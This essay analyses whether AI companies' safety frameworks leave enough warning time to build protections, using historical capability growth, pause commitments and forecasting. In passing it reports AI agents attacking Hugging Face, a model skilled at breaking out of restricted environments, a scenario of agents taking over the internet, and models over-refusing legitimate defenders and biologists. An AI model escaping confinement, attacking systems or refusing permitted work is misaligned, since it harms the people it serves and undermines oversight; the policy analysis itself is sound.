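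*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws in autumn 2026 that people nicknamed "Black October". Lambert expected the rise in reported flaws to continue for a long time. News reports described emergency responders as overstretched, but he took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. He may be right, since defenders have to find flaws before they can repair them. But a reported flaw also helps attackers until everyone has installed the repair.

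Faster progress could shorten the buffer further. If open-weight models stay two doublings of capability behind the frontier, outsiders have 14 months when capability doubles every 7 months, but only about 7 months when it doubles every 3.6 months, even though the capability gap has not changed. The lag in months therefore tends to shrink for the same reason a company's warning time does.

Delaying a release also does not necessarily give outsiders more time, since the company's competitors keep working. Defenders gain most if the company uses the delay to give them the model, or at least the flaws it has found. A company that keeps both the model and the danger secret until release may use up part of the buffer before anyone else knows it has begun.

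### What companies promise if protections are late

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks treats halting release and halting development as separate promises. A company that only delays a release may still train a stronger model.

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. But the commitment always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate the danger.

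Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it now only recommends security at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. It starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do so too or if it has a clear lead, whereas previously it started from strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals didn't have similar ones. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its remaining promises.

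In place of the pause, Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it is going ahead with development and release. If its reasons depend partly on how little its model adds to the existing danger, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

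Google exempts further development from some of the conditions in its framework, and it allows its security to match that of its rivals. Painter noticed an earlier version of the second provision in February 2025, just after Google updated its framework. As he remembered it, Google would follow the framework only if others did. He thought it was good for a company to admit this openly, because people could then tell governments that the companies had written suitable rules and lacked only a way to make everyone follow them.

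OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards. For the Critical level, it also calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet that level's standard. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

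| | If protections are late | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before February 2026 | Pause training and release | May lower its protections |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No promise to pause, but must explain its decision | Need not go beyond its basic protections |
| Google | Some conditions don't apply to further development | May match rivals' security |
| OpenAI | No release at High; no further development at Critical until it has set a standard | May lower its protections but must stay ahead of the rival |

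These exceptions are most likely to matter for the slowest protections. No company is close to SL5, so each can point to rivals that don't have it either, and if each may match the others, none has to reach it first. OpenAI's rule limits this somewhat, but a company can be more careful than a very careless rival and still have inadequate protections.

Painter thought developers would very likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because somebody else was crossing them. He worried most that they would keep pretending to manage the risk. He thought the public and governments might know what to do if several companies instead admitted that they were crossing lines they wished everyone had to respect.

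### The argument over dropping the pause promise

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old promise rested on a mistaken idea of what the evidence would look like. People had imagined a single line between safe and dangerous models, which a company would cross early enough to avoid serious harm but with evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. In practice, he found a "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that the risk is low and the point where anyone can show that it is high.

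Anthropic's experience with weapons assistance is his main example. More than nine months after the company adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI's uncertainty about biology has lasted even longer.

The grey zone makes it hard to choose a time to pause. If a company pauses at the beginning, it can't convince others that there is a danger, and Karnofsky expects that people would think it was raising a false alarm. Some competitors would see the pause as an opportunity. If the company waits for convincing evidence, it may already have exposed people to a serious risk for months or years. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but that nobody can define those circumstances clearly enough in advance to promise a pause.

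His other main argument is that strict consequences distort assessments. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own, which could have damaged the company severely. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that protections were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. But in the timing condition, even a modest bias of this kind lengthens the decision delay and could cause the company to miss an alarm.

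The fiercest criticism came from people who had taken the promise literally. In a long comment on Karnofsky's post, one critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself to the policy. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not achieve security against state-backed hackers. He had argued at the time that no company could achieve this and that Anthropic would end up changing the requirement. He therefore regards version 3.0 as a broken promise, and the original requirement as evidence that Anthropic misjudges how hard safety problems are. Karnofsky partly agrees, saying that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself and that he too had considered this level of security unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He had supported the requirement anyway, hoping companies would start working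 towards it and "figure something out".

GovAI also reacted badly at first and then became more favourable. It describes three choices Anthropic had. The company could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and it prefers the third choice because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

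GovAI still sees drawbacks. The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections, and a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. Admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report will not get the same reaction. Other companies may weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's reports. GovAI also thinks that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

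Karnofsky and GovAI largely agree that Anthropic would not have paused for years by itself, and they make a strong case for admitting it. The argument about pressure is a weaker reason for dropping the promise. If a company's own staff can't judge its models fairly when the stakes are high, the company could keep the promise and have outsiders judge the models. Karnofsky answers that outside review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Version 3.0 requires it only for extremely capable models whose reports Anthropic has heavily redacted, although the company is trying to arrange reviews sooner. Until outside reviews are routine, readers have to trust that Anthropic's own assessments have become more candid now that less depends on them.

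OpenAI invoked its Critical threshold for Astra even though this interrupted its own work, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. But a company that accepts a few weeks' delay might well behave differently if invoking the threshold meant a delay of three years.

### When waiting can replace warning

Holding a model back can make up for a lack of warning reasonably well when the missing protections take months. In the earlier example, a company surprised by a jump has to wait seven months, which is about the upper estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in cyberattack capability. For most of that time, the company keeps the capability from people who could not easily get it elsewhere.

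If the protections take three years, the wait is five to nine times as long as the lag. Long before it ends, attackers may be able to download a model as capable as the one the company is guarding. The wait might still slow everyone down somewhat, especially if competitors have been learning from the company's published models. But the lag was measured while the leading companies kept advancing, so it can't show how fast the others would progress if a leader stopped.

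How much waiting helps also depends on the danger. If a company fears that its own AI agents will act against it, it can stop using them, which makes its own computers safer whatever its rivals do. Waiting helps much less against theft, because the model's weights already exist. The company could delete them, but Karnofsky's account gives little reason to expect a company to destroy its most valuable product while the danger is still in the grey zone.

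The small prototype data centres Nevo proposes would make the wait more practical, because they could serve as emergency sites for models found after training to need the strongest security. A company could move such a model there and perhaps keep using it, since the prototypes could run models, though not pretrain them. Responding would then take as long as moving the model, rather than the years needed to build a secure facility. The government would have to build the sites before anyone knew which model would need them.

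## Do the frameworks pass when historical speeds are applied to them?

The crossing times, the companies' rules and the observed response times are enough for a rough test of whether protections would be ready in time. The test needs an assumed margin, because none of the three current frameworks gives one. Its other assumptions are:

- The threshold is at the top of the range that AI crossed, and the alarm is a quarter of the range below it.
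- Capability grows steadily, so the last quarter of the range takes a quarter of the crossing time.
- The company tests either every six months, the usual figure where a current rule contains a number, or every month.
- The tests never miss a model above the alarm level, and the company takes one month to decide what to do.
- Work on protections begins only after the decision. It takes one month (roughly what OpenAI needed to finish its safeguards for Astra), six months, or three years (the upper estimate for security against the most capable states).

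Four speeds cover most of the record.

| Skill | Range crossed | Crossing time | Alarm level to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | 49 years | 147 months |
| Image classification | Untrained person to one trained person | 36 months | 9 months |
| Go, professional stretch | First win against a professional to unbeaten by the best | 15 months | 3.75 months |
| Cyberattack at OpenAI | First model treated as High to "cannot rule out" Critical | 6 months | 1.5 months |

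The last row covers part of a company's danger scale rather than part of the human range. It runs from February to 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra.

### The results

Protections are ready in time if the figure in the last column is at least as long as the test interval, the decision and the response combined. Depending on the response, that total is 8, 13 or 43 months with tests every six months, and 3, 8 or 38 months with monthly tests.

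| | Tests every 6 months, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response | Tests every month, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Ready | Ready | Ready | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Image classification | Ready | Late | Late | Ready | Ready | Late |
| Go, professional stretch | Late | Late | Late | Ready | Late | Late |
| Cyberattack at OpenAI | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late |

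Protections are ready in 10 of the 24 combinations, and six of those are in chess.

In the image classification row, AI takes three years to cross the range, so it reaches the threshold nine months after the alarm level. In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level the day after a test. With six-monthly tests, the company finds out in month 6 and decides in month 7, which leaves two months. A one-month response is ready in month 8, with a month to spare. A six-month response is ready in month 13, four months late, and a three-year response is 34 months late. With monthly tests, the company decides in month 2 and finishes a six-month response in month 8, but a three-year response is still 29 months late.

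The worst case won't always happen. If the model is equally likely to reach the alarm level at any point between two tests, the six-month response in this row has a one-in-three chance of being ready under six-monthly testing, because the next test has to come within two months. In the Go row, a one-month response has a 29 percent chance. In the cyberattack row, the response can't be ready in time even if a test falls on the day the model reaches the alarm level, because deciding and building take at least two months and the model reaches the threshold in one and a half.

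That row looks worse than what happened at OpenAI, which released Astra with stronger safeguards at most 27 days after its decision. But OpenAI had treated the High rating itself as a warning, so its margin was the whole six months, and it had started work before that. The table describes a company that sets a later warning point and starts work only when a model reaches it.

### How wide would the margin have to be?

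The same figures give the smallest margin that passes, as a share of the range:

required margin = (test interval + decision + response) / crossing time.

| | Tests every 6 months, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response | Tests every month, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.4% | 2.2% | 7.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Image classification | 22% | 36% | 119% | 8% | 22% | 106% |
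| Go, professional stretch | 53% | 87% | 287% | 20% | 53% | 253% |
| Cyberattack at OpenAI | 133% | 217% | 717% | 50% | 133% | 633% |

In chess, an alarm about 154 Elo points below the threshold would have been enough even for a three-year response. A figure above 100 percent means that the alarm has to sound before AI enters the range. For a six-month response to Critical cyber capability, with tests every six months, a model would have had to reach the alarm level by July 2025, 13 months before August 2026. GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, was still below even the High level.

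A wider margin helps, but less than one might expect. The next table shows how many of the six combinations pass for each skill except chess, which always passes.

| Alarm's distance below the threshold | Image classification | Go | Cyberattack | Total out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the range | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Half | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The whole range | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

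Except in chess, no margin in the range leaves enough time for a three-year response. Monthly testing saves five months, so it is enough only for combinations that would otherwise fall short by five months or less.

The result also depends on the endpoints chosen. If the Go stretch ends with the win over Lee Sedol, it lasts five months instead of fifteen. A quarter of that is five or six weeks, and every combination in the row fails.

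### If growth is uneven

Steady growth is the most doubtful assumption, and we can check it against Go. According to Grace, human ranks run from 30 kyu through seven amateur dan grades and at least nine professional ones. If these 46 grades are equal steps, the point a quarter of the range below the top is about amateur 5 dan, which Zen reached in 2011. With steady progress over thirty years, that alarm would have come seven and a half years before the end of the crossing. It actually came five or six years before, which is still enough time for every response in the table.

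An alarm nearer the top would have been much less reliable. At a steady pace, programs would have taken more than four years to climb from 2-dan professional to the highest grade, but they took 15 months. Grace notes that the top ranks seem to be closer together, which explains part of the difference. Even so, a company that had measured the speed of progress in the slow years before AlphaGo would have expected far more warning than it got.

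Some of the passes in the first table are narrow. With six-monthly tests and a one-month response, image classification has one month to spare out of nine, so the protections are late if progress in the last quarter of the range is more than 12.5 percent faster than average. With monthly tests and the same response time, that progress could be three times as fast as average before the company missed the deadline.

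Even the meaning of "a quarter of the range" depends on the scale. Between 2012 and 2015, the best networks' error rate on ImageNet fell from 15.3 to 4.5 percent. The alarm should be set at 7.2 percent if progress is measured in percentage points, but at 6.1 percent if it is measured in equal proportional cuts in the error. A company that picked the wrong scale could easily lose its spare month.

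Every combination, including those in chess, fails if capability jumps by the full margin. In chess the margin is a quarter of the range, or about 525 Elo points, and AlphaGo gained 595 between the version that beat Fan Hui and the one that beat Lee Sedol. Smaller jumps reduce the warning time in proportion to their size. In image classification, a single jump of a ninth of the margin, less than 3 percent of the range, would use up the spare month.

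The assumption of steady growth is weakest for cyberattacks. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking out of restricted environments, and no tested model is known to fall between them. An alarm set three-quarters of the way from High to Critical might therefore have first gone off with Astra itself, giving the company no warning instead of six weeks.

### If the company may not use a model until it is protected

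If a rule forbids a company from using any model until it has tested and protected it, late protections delay the model's use instead of leading to unprotected use. The rule also limits how late the alarm can be. Even a company that schedules tests every six months must test a new model before using it, so it finds out by then if the model is above the threshold. The longest possible delay is therefore the time to decide plus the time to respond.

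| Months the model must wait | Tests every 6 months, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response | Tests every month, 1-month response | 6-month response | 3-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification | 0 | 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Go, professional stretch | 2 | 7 | 37 | 0 | 4.25 | 34.25 |
| Cyberattack at OpenAI | 2 | 7 | 37 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 36.5 |

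In the cyberattack row, monthly testing shortens the wait by only half a month, because when progress is that fast, most of the wait is response time.

A two-month wait is believable, since Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for about that long. Four to seven months would be much longer, and about three years is the kind of wait Karnofsky expects no company to accept on its own.

The rule has to cover the company's own staff too, because models in internal use may speed up the development of their successors.

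### If AI speeds up AI research

The analysis so far assumes that progress continues at a fixed speed. If AI does part of the research, each better model can help produce the next one sooner, so the margin shrinks faster and faster after the alarm.

Suppose the margin would last m months at the speed of progress on the day a model reaches the alarm level, and that this speed doubles every τ months. Then the margin really lasts

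t = τ × log₂(1 + m × ln 2 / τ) months.

The table applies this to the nine-month margin from image classification. Its last column gives the 13-month margin a company would need if it tested every six months, took one month to decide and took six months to respond.

| Speed of progress doubles every | A 9-month margin lasts | Margin needed for 13 months, at the starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 months | 13 months |
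| 12 months | 7.2 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 6.2 months | 30 months |
| 3 months | 4.9 months | 83 months |

The narrow passes in image classification need eight months, so even the slowest of these accelerations turns them into failures. In the fastest case, a company that tests every six months would see 13 months' worth of progress between tests. Its models could go from below the alarm level to above the threshold in that time, even though capability rose smoothly. More frequent tests would catch this rise but leave little time to respond. They would not catch a jump between one model and the next.

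#### Forethought's limit

One way to deal with this is to set the threshold on the speed of progress itself. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes this in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. AI would count as having the dangerous capability if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress means getting more capability from the same computing power, for example through better algorithms or data. A company that used to halve the computation needed to train a given model every 12 months would now halve it every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. Forethought thinks a threefold speed-up would probably require automating more than three-quarters of AI research tasks, and that progress might soon become faster still.

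The alarm sounds when software progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly the cause. To avoid reacting to a lucky period, the company checks whether it has made as much progress in 18 months as it used to make in three years. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The company should measure its progress every two months and pause development when the alarm sounds, unless the required protections are already in place.

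Forethought admits that if progress accelerates very suddenly, there will be little time between twofold and threefold, so this alarm "won't be effective". Averaging speed over past months makes the problem worse. Suppose software progress starts at the old pace and its speed doubles every 12 months. It becomes three times as fast after 19 months. The average over the previous 18 months does not reach twofold until month 20, so the alarm sounds about a month after the company has passed the threefold limit. The six-month average reaches twofold in month 15, which gives four months' notice. But the next measurement may be up to two months away and a decision takes another month, so the company could have as little as about one month to build protections.

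For sudden acceleration, Forethought therefore adds a second alarm, based on what the model can do. The company might give each new model ten AI research tasks to complete alone. If the model can't complete five, the company can argue that it won't greatly speed up research. The company may start with an easy test and replace it with a harder one when models come close to passing. Any test it uses must make it very implausible that a model could fail and still make software progress three times as fast.

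Forethought would have the company pause even though a model that passes the test may turn out to be harmless. The company would give a few employees access and run a randomised trial of how much the model helps them. If the company then goes ahead, Forethought says it should reconsider that decision every month for six months.

The second alarm can detect a sudden change as soon as there is a model to test, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build the protections. Forethought's list of protections includes security against well-resourced states, safeguards against AI corrupting the training of its successors, and an outside body that approves major decisions. The first belongs in the three-year column, so the proposal depends much more on the company's willingness to pause than on the time between the two speeds.

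#### How close the companies are

The best public evidence on the second kind of alarm is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task, by the time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
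|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can handle at a given success rate seems to have at least doubled in seven months. If OpenAI had set an alarm to trigger when agents completed half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents would have been far below that level in March and almost at it in October.

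The average combines very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. If people have to do the slowest steps, those steps limit how fast the whole process can go. The success rates also cover work that staff gave to agents, so they may partly reflect what staff had learned to delegate. Forethought's fixed set of tasks would avoid that problem.

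Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to the first kind of alarm, because it includes a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. The doubling has to be in the rate of overall capability progress, which also depends on computing power, so the condition is stricter than a doubling in the rate of software progress.

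Anthropic has had trouble interpreting this warning sign. METR (2026) criticised its February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It recommended measures that would show progress earlier.

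In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, while the timing test allows only one month for a decision.

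On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a newer estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as saying that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz also notes that an Anthropic document six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that one well-known forecaster had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

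Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic itself has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, also estimates what the doubling implies about software:

1. Overall capability depends on both computing power and software. If better software alone doubles the overall rate, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up.
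2. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in software, so about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the new pace may therefore already require a speed-up of about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

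By this estimate, Anthropic is between Forethought's alarm and limit, or already at the limit. The baselines differ, however. Forethought uses 2020 to 2023, and Cotra uses the years just before the acceleration. Cotra's second step also depends heavily on how much computing power limits research. If experiments are the main bottleneck, even a very large speed-up in researchers' work would raise the rate of progress only slightly.

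Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling in the rate of progress does not establish that another will follow, but a company that waited to find out would use up most of its warning time.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has a model above the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's agents improved so fast this year that Anthropic may never have clear evidence of such a lead.

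### Objections to the test

There is good reason not to expect AI to advance as fast in biological weapons as AlphaGo did in games. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen gets little feedback until somebody does slow laboratory work. That reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where a program can see immediately whether an exploit works. Cyberattacks are also where the test gives the worst results. The four crossing times differ too widely to average, since the longest is about 98 times the shortest. Each row shows what would happen if a dangerous skill grew at that speed, but not how likely such growth is.

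Success on benchmarks also differs from the ability to cause harm. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. For the length of task that the same models can complete with 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have replied that some real tasks may be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate.

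If Naam is right about the gap, dangerous abilities will arrive later than the benchmarks suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 to 35 months at METR's two rates. But a constant gap doesn't lengthen the warning time, because it delays the alarm level and the threshold equally. The warning time grows only if real-world ability also improves more slowly. Naam argues that it does, based on the change in OpenAI's internal figures between June and October. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and over a slightly longer period OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks.

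The most serious objection is that comparing a model's skill with a human's doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Nothing dangerous happens when a program classifies photographs better than one trained person. A model might be dangerous far below the level of the best human if thousands of copies can work cheaply at once, or fairly harmless above that level if the user lacks equipment and materials. The top of the human range is therefore an arbitrary threshold.

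The test can still work despite this if progress is about as fast at the real danger level as it is in the human range. Chess programs improved at almost the same speed above the human range as within it. AI Impacts gives the best program a rating of 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. Between beginner level and the best human, programs had gained 43 points a year. In Go, the speed changed greatly from one part of the range to another. A company that doesn't know whether its dangerous capability resembles chess or Go can't use a historical crossing time to set an alarm. It has to measure how fast its own models are improving near the danger level and allow for the possibility that progress will speed up.

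## Which changes would leave more time, and what would they cost?

Under the timing condition, M/g ≥ T + d + R, a company can gain time in only a few ways. It can build protections before a test shows they are needed, so that little of R remains after the alarm. It can forecast when a model will reach the threshold and start work without waiting for the next test. It can also test more often, which reduces T, or slow the growth rate, g. The table applies each change to the company in the earlier example, with capability doubling every 3.6 months.

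| Change | Time left for building (6 months needed) | After a jump past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 months | 7 months late |
| Protections already built | None needed | Ready, if they suit the new level |
| Correct forecast a year ahead | 11 months | Ready, if the forecast included the jump |
| Monthly tests | 5.2 months | 7 months late |
| Growth half as fast | 7.4 months | 7 months late |

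### Protecting before a test requires it

OpenAI applied the first approach to cyberattack in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach High. It also started preparing people outside the company. Axios reported that OpenAI was privately testing Aardvark, a tool that helps developers find security gaps in their own products, and planned a council of experienced defenders to work with its teams. After announcing the change, OpenAI released only one coding model that it judged to be below High before the first one it treated as High, so the precaution came one release early.

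Planning for a danger that doesn't arrive wastes some staff time, but customers notice nothing. Restricting a harmless model costs them something every day. Suppose that restricting a harmless model until the next one appears costs C, and that releasing a dangerous one without protections would do expected harm H. If the company thinks there is a probability p that its model is dangerous, restriction is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or

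p > C/(C + H).

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 20 times the cost of restricting it, the company should restrict any model with more than about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. For models right at that threshold, it would restrict about 20 harmless ones for every dangerous one, so a long run of false alarms doesn't prove that the company has set its threshold badly. But the company loses sales when it restricts a model, while most of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on strangers, so a company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high.

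Restrictions also burden legitimate users. The ordinary version of Astra refuses nearly all requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, though defenders make such requests as well as attackers. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. The evidence in biology is much weaker, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept precautions in place for many months without establishing that their models need them. If the models are below the threshold, biologists have faced unnecessary refusals all that time. The precautions also have no natural end, because by the time anyone could show that a model was harmless, the company would have replaced it with a stronger one. Giving vetted users fuller access reduces the burden but requires someone to vet them.

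An early protection may also address the wrong danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this is why Anthropic, the company he runs, supported only transparency laws at first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so he thought detailed rules might impose pointless work and miss the most important risks. Similarly, OpenAI had prepared mainly for misuse by customers when its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

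This is still the best of the four changes against a jump, because protections that are already running don't depend on any warning. They only have to be strong enough for the level the model reaches. A company that has prepared for High is partly exposed if its next model is Critical, and preparing for Critical all the time would be far more expensive. Some security takes three years to build, so a company still needs some idea of when it will be necessary.

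### Forecasting the threshold

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template with the deliberately low alarm levels, describes one way to estimate when a model will reach an early-warning score. The company sets this score for each danger so that it can be confident a model scoring lower has not reached the threshold. It then fits a scaling law, a curve that relates test scores to training computation, and extends it to find how much more computation would bring a model to the early-warning score. The company uses its training plans to turn that amount into a date. METR also wants curves for the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's abilities, since better tools can raise a score without more training.

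Suppose scores follow the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks, but with the logarithm of effective compute in place of capability. One model scores 20 percent, a second with four times the effective compute scores 35 percent, and the early-warning score is 60 percent. The forecast depends heavily on the second model's score.

| Second model's score | Further effective compute needed | Time at 10x a year |
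|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25x | 17 months |
| 35% | 6.4x | 10 months |
| 40% | 3.1x | 6 months |

On a test of 100 questions, luck could easily move the score by five points in either direction. A company that needs seven months to decide and build could therefore have plenty of time or already be a month late, and it couldn't tell which from these two results. Testing more models on more questions would narrow the range.

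METR's template makes the forecast part of a rule. Before scaling up a leading model, a company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training will not take the model past any threshold for which the company lacks protections. An outside reviewer must approve the case, and the company may not train the model further than the case allows. If the forecast is too uncertain to support the argument, the company must stop development. A company that only watches for alarms can keep going until it has evidence of danger.

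Such a rule works well while models are far from the threshold, because the company only has to show that the next model will be too weak to do the harm. Near the threshold, it has to rely on its protections instead. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

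Experts' forecasts of dangerous capabilities have a poor record so far. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts did consider the capability important. The median expert estimated that it would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

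The test consists of written questions, so o3's result doesn't show that it could guide a novice through real laboratory work. But a company relying on these experts to time its preparations would have started about five years late. Two of this year's other forecasts, Cotra's of time horizons and a well-known forecaster's of how much AI research would accelerate, also looked too slow, at least at first. This is a small sample, and people write more about wrong forecasts than accurate ones.

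A company can allow for late forecasts by starting earlier. If the forecast date is L months away and the model might arrive e months before it, the company is ready only if

L − e ≥ d + R.

If the company needs a month to decide and six months to build, and its forecast could be off by up to a year, it has to start when the forecast still puts the threshold 19 months away. If the forecast could be off by five years, the company would have to start more than five and a half years ahead, before most of these models' developers had seriously begun training language models. It would do better to plan around the early end of the forecast range than the most likely date.

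In a more recent forecast of this kind, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The essay gives no calculation that others could check. But if the early end of the range is right, a company that began a seven-month response to the essay in September 2026 would finish a month too late.

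Forecasting costs much less than training a model. The larger expense is starting costly work for a danger that may come much later or not at all. Companies can use scaling laws to anticipate a jump that comes from a planned increase in computation, because they know the size of the increase beforehand. Scaling laws are little help with a new training method, which changes how performance improves with computation.

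### Testing smaller steps

A company can reduce its dependence on forecasts by testing unfinished versions of a model and not letting its staff use each version until the tests are done. The LessWrong user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, turns this into a rule that outsiders could check. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. The hash prevents the developer from testing one version and then using another.

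The rule allows training to continue during the wait. Annawang considered also blocking the next stage of training, but thought this would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking training would also let better methods accumulate, and the developer could then apply them all at once when training resumed. An auditor could allow early use of a checkpoint in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a corrected model to counter one already causing damage.

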